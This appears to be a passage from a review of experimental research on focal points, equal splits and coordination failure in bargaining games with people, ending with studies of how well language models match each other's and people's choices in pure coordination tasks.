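Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested this by keeping the matching format and strengthening the cue. Two players each chose a slice of a pie with one red slice, and earned money only if they chose the same slice. All the other slices were white, so the red slice stood out more as the pie had more slices. One white slice reversed the payoffs of the red one, and any other white slices paid the same as the red. The 210 participants each saw pies of only one size and received no feedback until the end. Their match rates were as follows:

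| Payoffs on the red slice | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 58% | 71% | 84% | 85% |
| 10.10 and 10 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 61% |
| 11 and 10 | 50% | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| 13 and 8 | 49% | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| 15 and 6 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 57% |

With two slices, conflict reduced the match rate to that of a coin toss, much as Crawford had found. With 11 slices, people matched at least 57% of the time in every game. The strength of the cue therefore probably explains part of the difference between Crawford's results and those from the table. But conflict still reduced matching when the cue was stronger, since a difference of only 0.10 lowered the match rate from 85% to 61% on the largest pie.

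In a second experiment, 98 people saw pies of every size, and they chose the red slice much more often. On a two-slice pie with payoffs of 10.10 and 10, 85% chose it, compared with 54% of people who saw only two-slice pies. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people recognise the red slice as a solution on a large pie, where it is obvious, and then apply the same idea to small ones. If so, people can learn to use a cue without seeing whether it worked.

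### Conflict or inequality

In the battle of the sexes, unlike in a pure coordination game, the players disagree about which match is better, and one of them ends up with less than the other whichever match they reach. Either difference could explain why people fail to use a cue. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) introduced a new game to separate the two.

In the story behind this game, the couple who cannot reach each other have already settled on pizza, but there are two pizzerias. She will enjoy the meal more than he will at either place, and neither of them cares which one they meet at. On the bargaining table, each disc therefore has a separate value for each player. For example, both discs might be worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other.

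The experiment had 200 participants, who again received no feedback between games. The average match rates were:

| Game | Do interests conflict? | Are payoffs unequal? | Neutral layout | Closeness cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | No | No | 46% | 80% |
| Pizza night | No | Yes | 44% | 73% |
| Battle of the sexes | Yes | Yes | 38% | 51% |

With the closeness cue, inequality alone lowered the match rate by 7 percentage points, and adding a conflict of interest lowered it by another 22. The amount of inequality made little difference in the pizza night game. Even when one player stood to get £17 and the other £4, 93% of disadvantaged players who claimed a single disc claimed the nearer one.

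People also accepted inequality when it made one player better off without making the other worse off. In one game without a closeness cue, one match gave both players the smaller amount, while the other gave one player the larger amount and the other player the smaller. About nine in ten single-disc claims by players in each role were consistent with the unequal but more valuable match. The tendency was weaker in a study by Zoe Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen. Isoni and colleagues report that 60% of players in that study chose payoffs of 7 and 6, while 40% chose 6 each.

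These results suggest that an equal split helps players mainly because it gives them nothing to disagree about, and less because people cannot tolerate an unequal outcome. Most people accept an unequal division when it is the only one on offer. They have trouble coordinating when there are two unequal divisions and each player prefers a different one.

The pizza night experiment also reproduced Crawford's reversal. In the battle of the sexes without a closeness cue, 21% of single-disc claims were for the more valuable disc when the discs were worth £11 and £10, but 73% were when they were worth £17 and £4. Pairing these players at random gives match rates of 33% and 39%. With the £11 and £10 discs, most failures came from both players claiming the less valuable disc, so advice to be less greedy would have led to fewer matches.

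### Hiding the conflict

In experiments, both players usually know exactly who gains from each outcome. People outside the laboratory often don't, and their uncertainty might make a neutral cue more useful. Isoni and colleagues tested this in 2019 by varying what players knew about the discs. Players knew all the values in one condition and only their own values in another. In a third, they knew the two possible values but not which disc had which value for either player.

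The researchers expected hidden payoffs to make players rely more on the closeness cue. But participants who knew only their own payoffs still took them into account, and matched no more often, and perhaps less often, than in the ordinary battle of the sexes.

When players did not know which disc was worth more to them, the cue worked better, but they still claimed the near disc less often than in a pure coordination game. They had no private preference to follow, so self-interest cannot easily explain the difference. Uncertainty about payoffs may distract people from the cue. Whatever the reason, hiding the other player's payoffs does not make a division easier to agree on.

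### Cues about the players

A label can also belong to a player rather than an option or object, and this may work better because it directly identifies who should get more. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and coauthors with payoffs of 600 and 200 points. In the plain game, the players reached the match that favoured the first player, Row, 19% of the time, close to the 18.75% expected under the mixed equilibrium.

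Cooper and his coauthors then allowed Row to skip the game, in which case both players would get 100 points. That is less than either player would get from any match, so the option should not have mattered. Yet pairs reached Row's preferred match 63% of the time. When Row instead chose before the other player, the figure was 62%. Neither change gave the other player any information about what Row had done. Most likely, the changes made Row stand out, and both players took this as a reason for Row to get more.

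Some player labels, such as gender, are not neutral. Håkan Holm told participants in Sweden whether their opponent was a man or a woman, and both men and women insisted on their favourite more often against women. This helped mixed pairs to match because the man tended to insist and the woman to give way. Two women matched less often because each had a reason to insist. A third study, in the United States, found the effect only among women. Participants knew the genders were those of real people, so their choices may reflect attitudes to men and women as well as a search for a cue.

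Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had pairs of people act together as a single player. These groups chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs did not differ much.

### When one of the options is equal

Most of these games offer no equal split, so they cannot show whether people would choose one over an unequal split that a cue points to. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing added an equal option in an experiment with participants from the United States and India. As Isoni and colleagues describe it, matching on purple favoured one player, matching on orange favoured the other, and matching on green gave both the same middling amount. When no label stood out, participants chose green most often.

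The researchers also made one of the labels more salient. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow the salient label when it marked an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly when it marked the equal one. The equal split was therefore a good default, but a neutral cue could draw some people away from it. Players who do not know each other's background may fail to coordinate if one follows the cue and the other chooses the equal split.

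Crawford's team found something similar when they added a third option to their games. The salient label sometimes raised coordination above chance, particularly when it marked an option that paid both players the same. In these games, the label and the equal division pointed both players to the same option. A separate question is what happens when facts about the players, such as their contributions or disagreement payoffs, favor an unequal division.

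### Level-k reasoning or team reasoning

Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden ran the three-option game described above, in which two players who choose the same option get 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 each. Isoni and colleagues report that 69% of players chose the equal option, which team reasoning predicts but level-k reasoning does not.

When the third option paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6% chose it. It was still the only option without a mirror image, and still offered each player more than the 4.75 they could expect if both chose at random between the other two. A search for the best shared rule should therefore have led people to it again, but they behaved as level-k reasoning predicts. They may have avoided it because its payoffs were no longer equal. If so, equality accounts for part of the earlier result that team reasoning seemed to explain.

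The clearest test for bargaining comes from the 2025 paper by Isoni and colleagues, who ran it alongside their original bargaining-table experiment. They used the same 24 layouts with 100 new participants and changed one rule. Each disc now counted separately, so if both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc. A self-interested player should then claim every disc, because claiming a disc wins it if the other player hasn't claimed it and loses nothing otherwise. Level-k reasoning leads to the same choice at every level above 0, whatever level-0 players do. But if both players claim every disc, they both earn nothing.

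Team reasoners would instead look for a division that uses all the discs and is as equal as possible, such as £5 each or £6 and £5. Each would claim only one share, even though claiming more could not reduce their own payoff.

Over the whole experiment, 41 people claimed everything in most games, while 45 mostly claimed one share of the most equal division. The proportion who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63% across the layouts and exceeded half in only four. When the layout had a closeness cue and the most equal division had unequal shares, players on the poorer side who claimed one of those shares chose the smaller one 68% of the time.

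A dislike of inequality does not explain well why some players claimed only the smaller share. Suppose the discs are worth £10 and £1, and a player expects the other to claim the £10 disc. If the player claims only the £1 disc, they get £1 and the other gets £10. If they claim both discs, they still get £1 but the other gets nothing. Someone who hates being behind should therefore claim both, because that turns a gap of £9 against them into a gap of £1 in their favour.

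Another unselfish motive could explain this behaviour without team reasoning. A player who wanted to maximise the combined earnings would leave a disc alone if they thought the other player more likely than not to claim it, which is still a best reply to a prediction. The results are strong evidence that not everyone is a self-interested level-k reasoner, but weaker evidence of exactly how the others were thinking.

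Neither theory explains all the results. Level-k reasoning explains why people are too polite over small sums and too stubborn over large ones, and team reasoning explains why about half of people hold back when they could safely claim more. In their usual forms, neither predicts that adding white slices to a pie will make people choose the red slice more often. People also do not divide neatly into two types, since only 27 of the 100 participants in the 2025 experiment used the same strategy in every game.

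How people reason may depend on how they see the other player. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* reports evidence that prior interaction is enough to make people more likely to use team reasoning when they bargain. Strangers have no such history, and they lose out when they reason differently from each other. If one player claims a fair share and the other claims everything, the fair player gets nothing under either set of rules. The greedy player keeps the discs that only they claimed if each disc counts separately, but also gets nothing if one contested disc cancels the whole agreement, as in the original bargaining table.

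## Experiments with people: when the two sides are not in equal positions

Facts about the players can give one of them a better claim to the money, unlike the color of a slice or the closeness of a disc. If one player contributed more, lost out last time or has more to fall back on, an unequal division may look fair. The equal split also looks fair, so players who both want a fair result have two divisions to choose from, and each player usually does better under a different one.

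### Equal tickets or equal money

Alvin Roth and his colleagues built this conflict into a series of experiments that began in 1979. Two players bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of winning a prize. The players could have different prizes, so a ticket might be worth more to one than to the other. If they did not agree before time ran out, both got nothing.

Suppose one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5. With 50 tickets each, they have the same chance of winning, but one wins $10 on average and the other only $2.50. If the player with the $20 prize takes 20 tickets and the other takes 80, each wins $4 on average. Nash's solution selects 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are. A larger prize multiplies all of a player's possible gains by the same factor, so it does not change which division has the largest Nash product.

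People were less consistent. According to the review by Isoni and colleagues, Roth and Michael Malouf found that equal tickets were particularly common when each player knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes, they often agreed on equal expected money. Roth and Keith Murnighan then varied who knew what. Agreements moved towards equal money if the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, and towards equal tickets otherwise. This makes sense, because only that player gains from equal money, and they can't ask for it without knowing the other prize is larger.

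Another version stated the prizes in chips and hid the chips' value in money. Players then tended to equalise the number of chips they could expect to win. The second fair division can apparently be based on whatever measure the players can see.

All of these players could negotiate. *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations* (Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) recounts that players with the smaller prize sent messages arguing for more than half of the tickets as compensation. If each player could have made only one demand, a player asking for 80 tickets and a partner asking for 50 would both have got nothing. Roth's experiments show that people recognise two kinds of equality in these games, but not how often demands based on them would conflict if the players couldn't talk.

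### The four aces

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested this in a demand game in 1992. They gave each player four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and any other combination was worthless. When both players held aces, they could pool their cards, but first each had to name a share of the £10.

A player with three aces has no more power than a player with one, since neither can earn anything alone. Both disagreement payoffs are zero, so Nash's solution and risk dominance select £5 each however the aces fall. But the aces suggest another division, in which each ace earns its holder £2.50. Isoni and colleagues report these demands:

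| Aces held | Asked for £5 | Asked for £2.50 per ace | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) | 19% |
| Two | 95% | The same £5 | 5% |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) | 36%, including 24% who asked for £6 |

When each player held two aces, at least 90% of randomly formed pairs would both ask for £5, so at most 10% could fail. When one player held one ace and the other three, at least 17% of pairs would fail, because 48% of one-ace players asked for £5 and 36% of three-ace players asked for £6 or £7.50. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the other demands may also have been incompatible.

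Just as many pairs (17%) would make the opposite mistake. The player with one ace would ask for £2.50 and the player with three would ask for £5, leaving £2.50 unclaimed. Only a quarter of pairs would agree on £5 each, and 4% would agree on £2.50 and £7.50.

The three-ace players who asked for £5 were right to do so if they cared only about money. At least 81% of one-ace players asked for £5 or less, so a demand of £5 earned at least £4.05 on average. A demand of £7.50 succeeded against at most 52% of them and earned no more than £3.90 on average. Many three-ace players asked for £6, perhaps as a compromise between £5 and £7.50, but this earned less than £5 did because it was incompatible with the most common demand.

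A player with one ace, however, would have earned more from a compromise demand of £4 than from the amount that either idea of fairness recommends. A demand of £4 is compatible with a three-ace player's demand of £5 or £6, so it would have succeeded against at least 76% of three-ace players and earned at least £3.04 on average. On the same count, a demand of £5 would have succeeded against 52% and earned £2.60. The review does not list every demand, but the missing ones are too few to change which demand earns more.

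### Unequal disagreement payoffs

Unequal disagreement payoffs change both what seems fair and what each player stands to lose, whereas the aces changed only what seemed fair. Anbarci and Feltovich measure how strongly players respond to these payoffs by adding the effect of a player's own disagreement payoff on their demand to the absolute value of the effect of the other player's. In standard theory, each is one half, so the sum is one if players follow the theory and zero if they always ask for half.

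In an experiment published in 2013, the disagreement payoffs were random amounts between 5% and 45% of the total. The combined response was about 0.4 when players made one demand each, at the same time, and about 0.6 when they could exchange proposals. On average, players used their position about half as much as theory predicts.

People may ignore an advantage they got by luck, so in their later experiment Anbarci and Feltovich had players earn their disagreement payoffs. The 176 participants, at the University of Aberdeen, spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers and earned £0.15 for each string. In half of the rounds, they then bargained with a randomly chosen partner over £10, with what they had just earned as their disagreement payoff. Both players knew both disagreement payoffs. One player's was usually higher because the researchers gave half of the participants shorter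 strings without telling them.

Some participants made a single demand in each of five bargaining rounds. Others had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked, but could not send any other messages. The results were:

| | Single demands | Open bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Combined response when neither disagreement payoff exceeded half | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Combined response when one disagreement payoff exceeded half | 0.70 | 0.82 |
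| Impasse rate, all pairs | 38% | 20% |

A combined response of 0.27 is very low. In the 40-and-0 example, it would lead to demands of about 55 and 45, assuming they add up to 100, whereas theory predicts 70 and 30. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.53), but even the top of that range is far below one.

The losses were also large. Without an agreement, the favoured player received an average of 43% of the £10 and the other player 25%, so the surplus from agreeing was only about 31%. More than a third of the pairs who made single demands lost this surplus, and those who agreed left about 5% of the £10 unclaimed. If the surplus was about the same size in pairs that agreed and pairs that didn't, players who made single demands captured only about half of it, compared with about four-fifths for players who could exchange proposals.

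A dislike of inequality can't fully explain why people respond so little. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that people have no obvious reason to dislike inequality more when they make a single demand than when they can revise their proposals. Uncertainty about the other player is a better explanation. Someone with only one chance to name an amount may ask for half because it seems the safest guess, while someone who can revise a proposal can start higher.

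An experiment by Sven Fischer, Werner Güth and Kerstin Pull supports this explanation. Each player submitted an ambitious demand and a fallback demand at the same time, and the fallback demands counted only if the ambitious ones were incompatible. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate combined responses of 0.71 for the ambitious demands and 0.78 for the fallback demands. Players seem to have made much more use of their position when the rules gave them a second chance, although this compares different experiments.

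### When an equal split costs one side money

In about a quarter of pairs, one player had earned a disagreement payoff of more than £5. A player who would get £6 without a deal loses £1 by agreeing to an equal split, so £5 each is no longer an equilibrium. When players made single demands, equal splits fell from 54% of agreements to 5% in these pairs, and the combined response rose from 0.27 to 0.70. This suggests that people mainly favour an equal split when it leaves both sides better off than no deal.

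The response was still below one with single demands. Anbarci and Feltovich found a response close enough to one to be consistent with full use of bargaining power only in open bargaining with one disagreement payoff above half. They report one impasse rate for all pairs, so it is unclear whether players failed to agree more or less often when the equal split was no longer a sensible option.

In earlier experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, one player could get around 80% of the money without any agreement, yet many pairs split it equally. The players bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of their agreement, which probably made it embarrassing to insist on more. In a follow-up, players used their advantage more if they had won it in a game of skill and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. Even then, the favoured players received less on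 average than they could have got without agreeing.

Whether players earn their position seems to matter less than whether an equal split would cost them money. When players made single demands and neither disagreement payoff exceeded half the money, Aberdeen participants, who had earned their positions, responded to them no more strongly than participants in the 2013 experiment, whose positions were random. Feltovich later compared earned and random positions directly and found a small but significant increase in players' response when they had earned their positions.

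How the problem is described may matter more. If players first received their disagreement payoffs and then bargained over what was left, the amounts at stake would be almost the same. But Anbarci and Feltovich expect that most people would split the remainder equally, which would produce a combined response of one. They did not test this. If they are right, the same two players could settle on 50/50 or 70/30 depending on which sum they thought they were dividing.

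### A history that only one side wants to settle

Past events can create a claim even when the players' current positions are equal. Dezső and colleagues asked pairs of people in Budapest to answer trivia questions for money, which went into a joint pot. In some pairs each player got half the pot, and in others the player with more correct answers took it all. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the winner was decided largely by chance.

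The players then took a second quiz and bargained over a new pot. Each named an amount without seeing the other's demand. If the demands were incompatible, both tried once more. A second failure cost them a fifth of the money, and they received a random division of the rest. The experiments included 196 pairs:

| What had happened to the first pot | First demands incompatible | Failed twice |
|---|---|---|
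| The same two players had split it equally | 36% | 7.7% |
| One player had won a pot and the other had lost one, but with different partners | 50% | 8.6% |
| One of these two players had taken it all | 60% | 27.7% |

The impasse rate after two attempts was more than three times as high when the winner had gained at the loser's expense as when the two had won and lost with other partners. Each player could see how the other had done in both cases, so inequality alone does not explain the difference. The losers seem to have wanted compensation only from the person who had taken their money.

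The two sides differed most on their second attempt. Losers who faced the same winner again asked for an average of 55% of the pot, while winners asked for 47%. Among these losers, 41% repeated their first demand exactly, compared with 14% of the winners. Both players knew the same facts, but only the losers acted as if the first pot was relevant to the second.

The first attempt is closer to a single-round demand game. Even pairs with an equal history failed on their first attempt 36% of the time, although players may have asked for more because they knew they would get another chance.

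### Each side's idea of a fair share

Dezső and colleagues suspect that the players' ideas of fairness were self-serving, with each side favouring the principle that gave it more, but they did not test this. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) provide more direct evidence in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, because they asked players, before the bargaining began, what was fair.

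Participants played two department heads sharing a salary budget. In the past, the better performer had received 75% and the other 25%. A general knowledge quiz now decided who was the better performer, and the two had to divide a smaller budget. They could follow precedent and split it 75/25, or divide it equally.

Before bargaining, each player privately said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. In the group that then bargained freely, the better performers said on average that they should get 65%. The other players thought the better performers should get 56%, leaving 44% for themselves. Both sides agreed that the better performer deserved more than half, but the shares they thought fair for themselves added up to 109%.

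Their opening offers were further apart. Better performers who made the first offer asked for 72% on average, and worse performers who went first asked for 54%. These shares add up to 126%, yet only one of the 29 pairs failed to agree. The pairs had ten minutes to exchange offers and messages, and the better performer ended up with 55% on average. People may ask for more in an opening offer than they would in a single demand, but they had no such reason to inflate their private judgments, which were still incompatible on average.

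Researchers disagree about how common this bias is. Dezső and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl as finding no sign of it, while Bolton and Karagözoğlu list the same experiment among those that did. But ideas of fairness can cause an impasse even when they aren't self-serving. If some people sincerely believe in equal shares and others in precedent, in some pairs each person's principle will happen to favour them.

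More information can make agreement less likely. Dezső and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein in which buyers and sellers negotiated a price, each knowing only their own limit. All the pairs agreed. When they negotiated the same sale again, this time knowing each other's limits, a significant proportion failed to agree. Camerer and Loewenstein thought that those who had done badly the first time were trying to recover their losses, while those who had done well saw no reason to help them.

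### When an impasse leads to a conflict

In most of these experiments, the rules alone decided what players got after an impasse. In a strike or a lawsuit, what each side gets depends partly on what the other side does next. In *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019), 316 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 200 units. If they failed to agree, one player kept all 200 and the other got 10. The disadvantaged player could accept this or start a costly conflict.

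In one version, a conflict cost each side 58 units and gave the disadvantaged player a 70% chance of winning 80 units from the other. That player would end up with 8 units on average, less than the 10 they would get by doing nothing. Yet when the outcome was a gamble, disadvantaged players escalated more than half the time. Miettinen and colleagues argue that people see being behind as a loss and will take risks to reduce it.

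A favoured player can therefore overestimate how safe an impasse is. In this version, someone who counted on keeping 200 units would have only 142 after winning the conflict and 62 after losing it. Players seemed to anticipate this, because they settled most often when conflict was expensive. Each player proposed a division and stated the least they would accept, and chance decided whose proposal counted, so the experiment was not a demand game.

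### Equality against a larger total

In a demand game, two demands for half use up the whole amount, so an equal split wastes nothing. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) tested how much the appeal of equality depends on this lack of waste. Pairs had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, each of which set the number of points each player would get. They could send messages, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

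In one set of games, the alternative to an equal contract paid one player 40 points and the other 120. In another, players could also choose its mirror image, 120 and 40. The researchers gradually lowered what the equal contract paid:

| Equal contract pays each player | Chose it over 40/120 | Chose it over 40/120 and 120/40 | Failed to agree, one alternative | Failed to agree, two alternatives |
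|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| 70 | 91% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 64% | 79% | 5% | 9% |
| 50 | 32% | 46% | 9% | 11% |
| 40 | 5% | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| 30 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 13% |

Almost everyone chose the equal contract when its total was the largest or close to it. When it gave each player 50 points, most pairs with one alternative chose the unequal contract, in which one player gave up 10 points so that the other could gain 70. When it gave each player 40 points, equality no longer helped the disadvantaged player, and almost no one chose it.

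Pairs also chose the equal contract less often when the unequal contracts became more unequal but offered a larger total. When the equal contract gave each person 50 points and there were two unequal alternatives, the share of pairs choosing equality fell from 71% to 36% as the larger payoff in the unequal contracts rose from 70 to 240.

Across all the games, pairs chose the equal contract more often when there were two unequal alternatives, probably because it served as a compromise. They also more often failed to agree, because each player had a contract to hold out for. Many pairs used the chat to play rock-paper-scissors for the larger payoff, which they could not have done without messages.

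These results show that people do not insist on equality regardless of the consequences. An equal split reduced the total in the experiments by Galeotti and colleagues, and it disadvantaged the stronger player in those by Anbarci and Feltovich. The results do not mean that people would abandon the equal split in a demand game, where an unequal division adds nothing to the total.

### When only one side feels the pull of half

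The appeal of an equal split can prevent impasse by leading the stronger player to ask for less. In the four-aces game, at least 48% of pairs would have failed if every player with three aces had asked for £7.50, compared with at most 19% if they had all asked for £5. Half of these players did ask for £5, which reduced the risk of failure for their partners as well as themselves.

But a weaker player who asks for half depends on the stronger player asking for no more than half, and 36% of three-ace players asked for more. The game would have been almost as safe if every player had followed the aces. Most failures came from pairs in which one player followed the aces, at least partly, and the other asked for half.

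The Aberdeen averages suggest that the pull towards half is stronger on the weaker side. Given the players' average disagreement payoffs, the equal-surplus split would have been 59% for the favoured player and 41% for the other. When they made single demands, favoured players asked for 56.3% on average and the others asked for 48.3%. The favoured players moved less than 3 points towards half while the others moved more than 7, so their average demands added up to 104.6%. The total would have been 100% if neither side had moved, or if both had moved all the way.

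This calculation makes the equal split look somewhat worse than it should, because people who were not drawn to it would not necessarily all settle on 59/41. They might each choose whichever principle gave them more, as some of Bolton and Karagözoğlu's players seem to have done, and fail to agree more often. Still, the appeal of an equal split cannot be relied on to prevent impasse when positions are unequal, because it does not restrain both sides. In Aberdeen, the weaker players asked for more than the equal-surplus split would have given them, and the favoured players asked for more than half.

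## Tests of whether language models find the same focal points

An equal split can help two language models coordinate only if each expects the other to see it as the obvious choice. Researchers have tested whether models agree on what is obvious by giving them pure coordination games, in which the players' interests don't conflict. The models didn't see the results of earlier games, so the only common ground they had came from their training and the description of the game.

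### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people. It reused 28 multiple-choice questions, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had given to around 50 people. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

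Each question came with one of three instructions, much like those Mehta and her coauthors devised. "Pick" lets the player take any option and earn its points. "Guess" rewards the player for naming the option a partner chooses. "Coordinate" rewards both players if they choose the same option and neither if they don't. For the last two, the prompt described the partner as another language model. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

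They measured success with the coordination index, which is another name for the match rate used in the experiments with people. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Suppose ten players choose among the five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 36/90, or 0.4. Multiplying this by the number of options, five, gives a normalised index of 2.0. Players who choose at random score 1 on average, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

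The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. The researchers pooled the answers, so a player often faced a different model. The pool matched more often than people did when merely picking. When guessing or coordinating, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham. The normalised scores for two of the families taken separately were:

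| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched far more often when they were trying to coordinate than when they were just picking. In Nottingham, their score rose by 0.98 from picking to coordinating, compared with 0.29 for the Llama models and 0.15 for the Qwen models. Most of the models' agreement was already present when they were just picking.

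Models from one family also match more often than models from several. In Nottingham, the Llama models scored 2.50 at coordinating and people scored 2.18, even though the full pool of seven models did worse than people. Of the four scores above, only the Qwen models' coordinating score was lower than people's, and only slightly, although Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperformed single families at both guessing and coordinating in Nottingham.

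### What stood out to people and to models

Three Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps between people and models. When the options were times of the week, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were prizes (champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing), people settled on money and scored 4.33 at coordinating. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when just picking. The third question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models nearly always chose whichever place came first.

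The models made some choices for reasons few people would anticipate. For example, given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the answers by whether each was the only option with some feature, the only one without it, central, or extreme. In Nottingham, people used most of these properties, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options. A preference for central options could help two models divide 100 units, since 50 is the middle of the possible demands. This is speculative because the pattern comes from one model, did not appear in Amsterdam, and depends on GPT-5.2's judgment of which options are central.

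### Longer reasoning and shuffled lists

Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The higher settings left the models' scores unchanged or made them worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first item on the list.

The first item is an excellent focal point if both players see the list in the same order, but it fails if the orders differ. In these games, neither player could know what order the other saw. An agent that reads its options from a database or a web page often can't know this either.

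The shuffling used only three orders, however, so a model that always took the first item would still match itself about a third of the time if each order began with a different item. On a five-option question, that gives a normalised score of 1.63, well above what people scored when picking. Some of the models' lead at picking may therefore come from the order of the list rather than a shared sense of which option stands out.

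Longer reasoning can also turn up a cue that is too obscure. When prompted to think about Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B at the high reasoning setting often chose 1978 from the list of years, because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. It chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. A partner who stopped reasoning sooner would probably choose 2000 rather than 1978.

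### Prompts about culture

The culture prompt nevertheless worked best overall. It told the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. Nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, for a coordinating score of 4.74. Across all the Nottingham questions, the Llama models' coordinating score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31. On the Amsterdam questions, the Qwen models' score rose from 1.92 to 2.80.

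Advice about focal points helped less. A prompt to pick an option entirely different from the others lowered the Qwen models' coordinating score in Nottingham to 1.69. Another prompt, which listed the four properties above in order of priority, lowered both families' scores there. The first prompt did help with the list of places. The models moved to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and matched each other about as often as people did. But people had chosen Florida, so a model following this advice would have failed to match most of them.

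In all these tests, both players received the same extra prompt. Two agents with different owners can't count on receiving the same prompt, and a common instruction is close to a shared commitment. The gains from the culture prompt suggest that the models can identify what people find salient but do not reliably use that information unless prompted.

The culture prompt also reduced coordination problems between models and people but did not eliminate them. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone. With the prompt, the gap fell to 0.49.

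### Five models from different companies

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal test of coordination among GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 75 short prompts, such as "an island", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. Together they earned 644 of a possible 1,500 points, so two models matched 43% of the time on average. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches out of a possible four per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, averaging 1.64.

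All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for "a minor lake". Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. They agreed less on some prompts where the author expected full agreement, including "an island" and "a moon". Asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok", which the other models were unlikely to choose. "A rich man" produced five different replies, including "nothing".

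The 43% is hard to interpret. Each model answered each prompt once, the author chose the prompts without much care, and a difference of one character counted as a failure. The test had no human players. It also had no condition in which the models answered without being asked to match, so it can't show whether they matched because they tried to or because they tend to give the same answers anyway. The author points to Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude discusses what other models would say and mentions Schelling points without any hint from the prompt. This shows that Claude understood the game, but not that understanding it raised the match rate.

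Giving the models more rounds might not solve the problem either. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) found that models were more erratic than people in a group game with feedback.

### How much comes from trying to match

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, supply both of the missing comparisons. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things in 12 open categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some prompts asked only for an answer, some rewarded matching an unseen partner, and some rewarded differing from one. People played with people and models with models. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and the match rates were:

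| | Just answering | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Models in self-play | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models matched much more often than people, but their whole lead was already present without an incentive to match. The incentive raised the match rate by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for models in self-play and 16 across all pairs of models. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of trying to match on models, because only the prompts with a reward included an instruction to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt without a reward, the self-play match rate fell to 45%.

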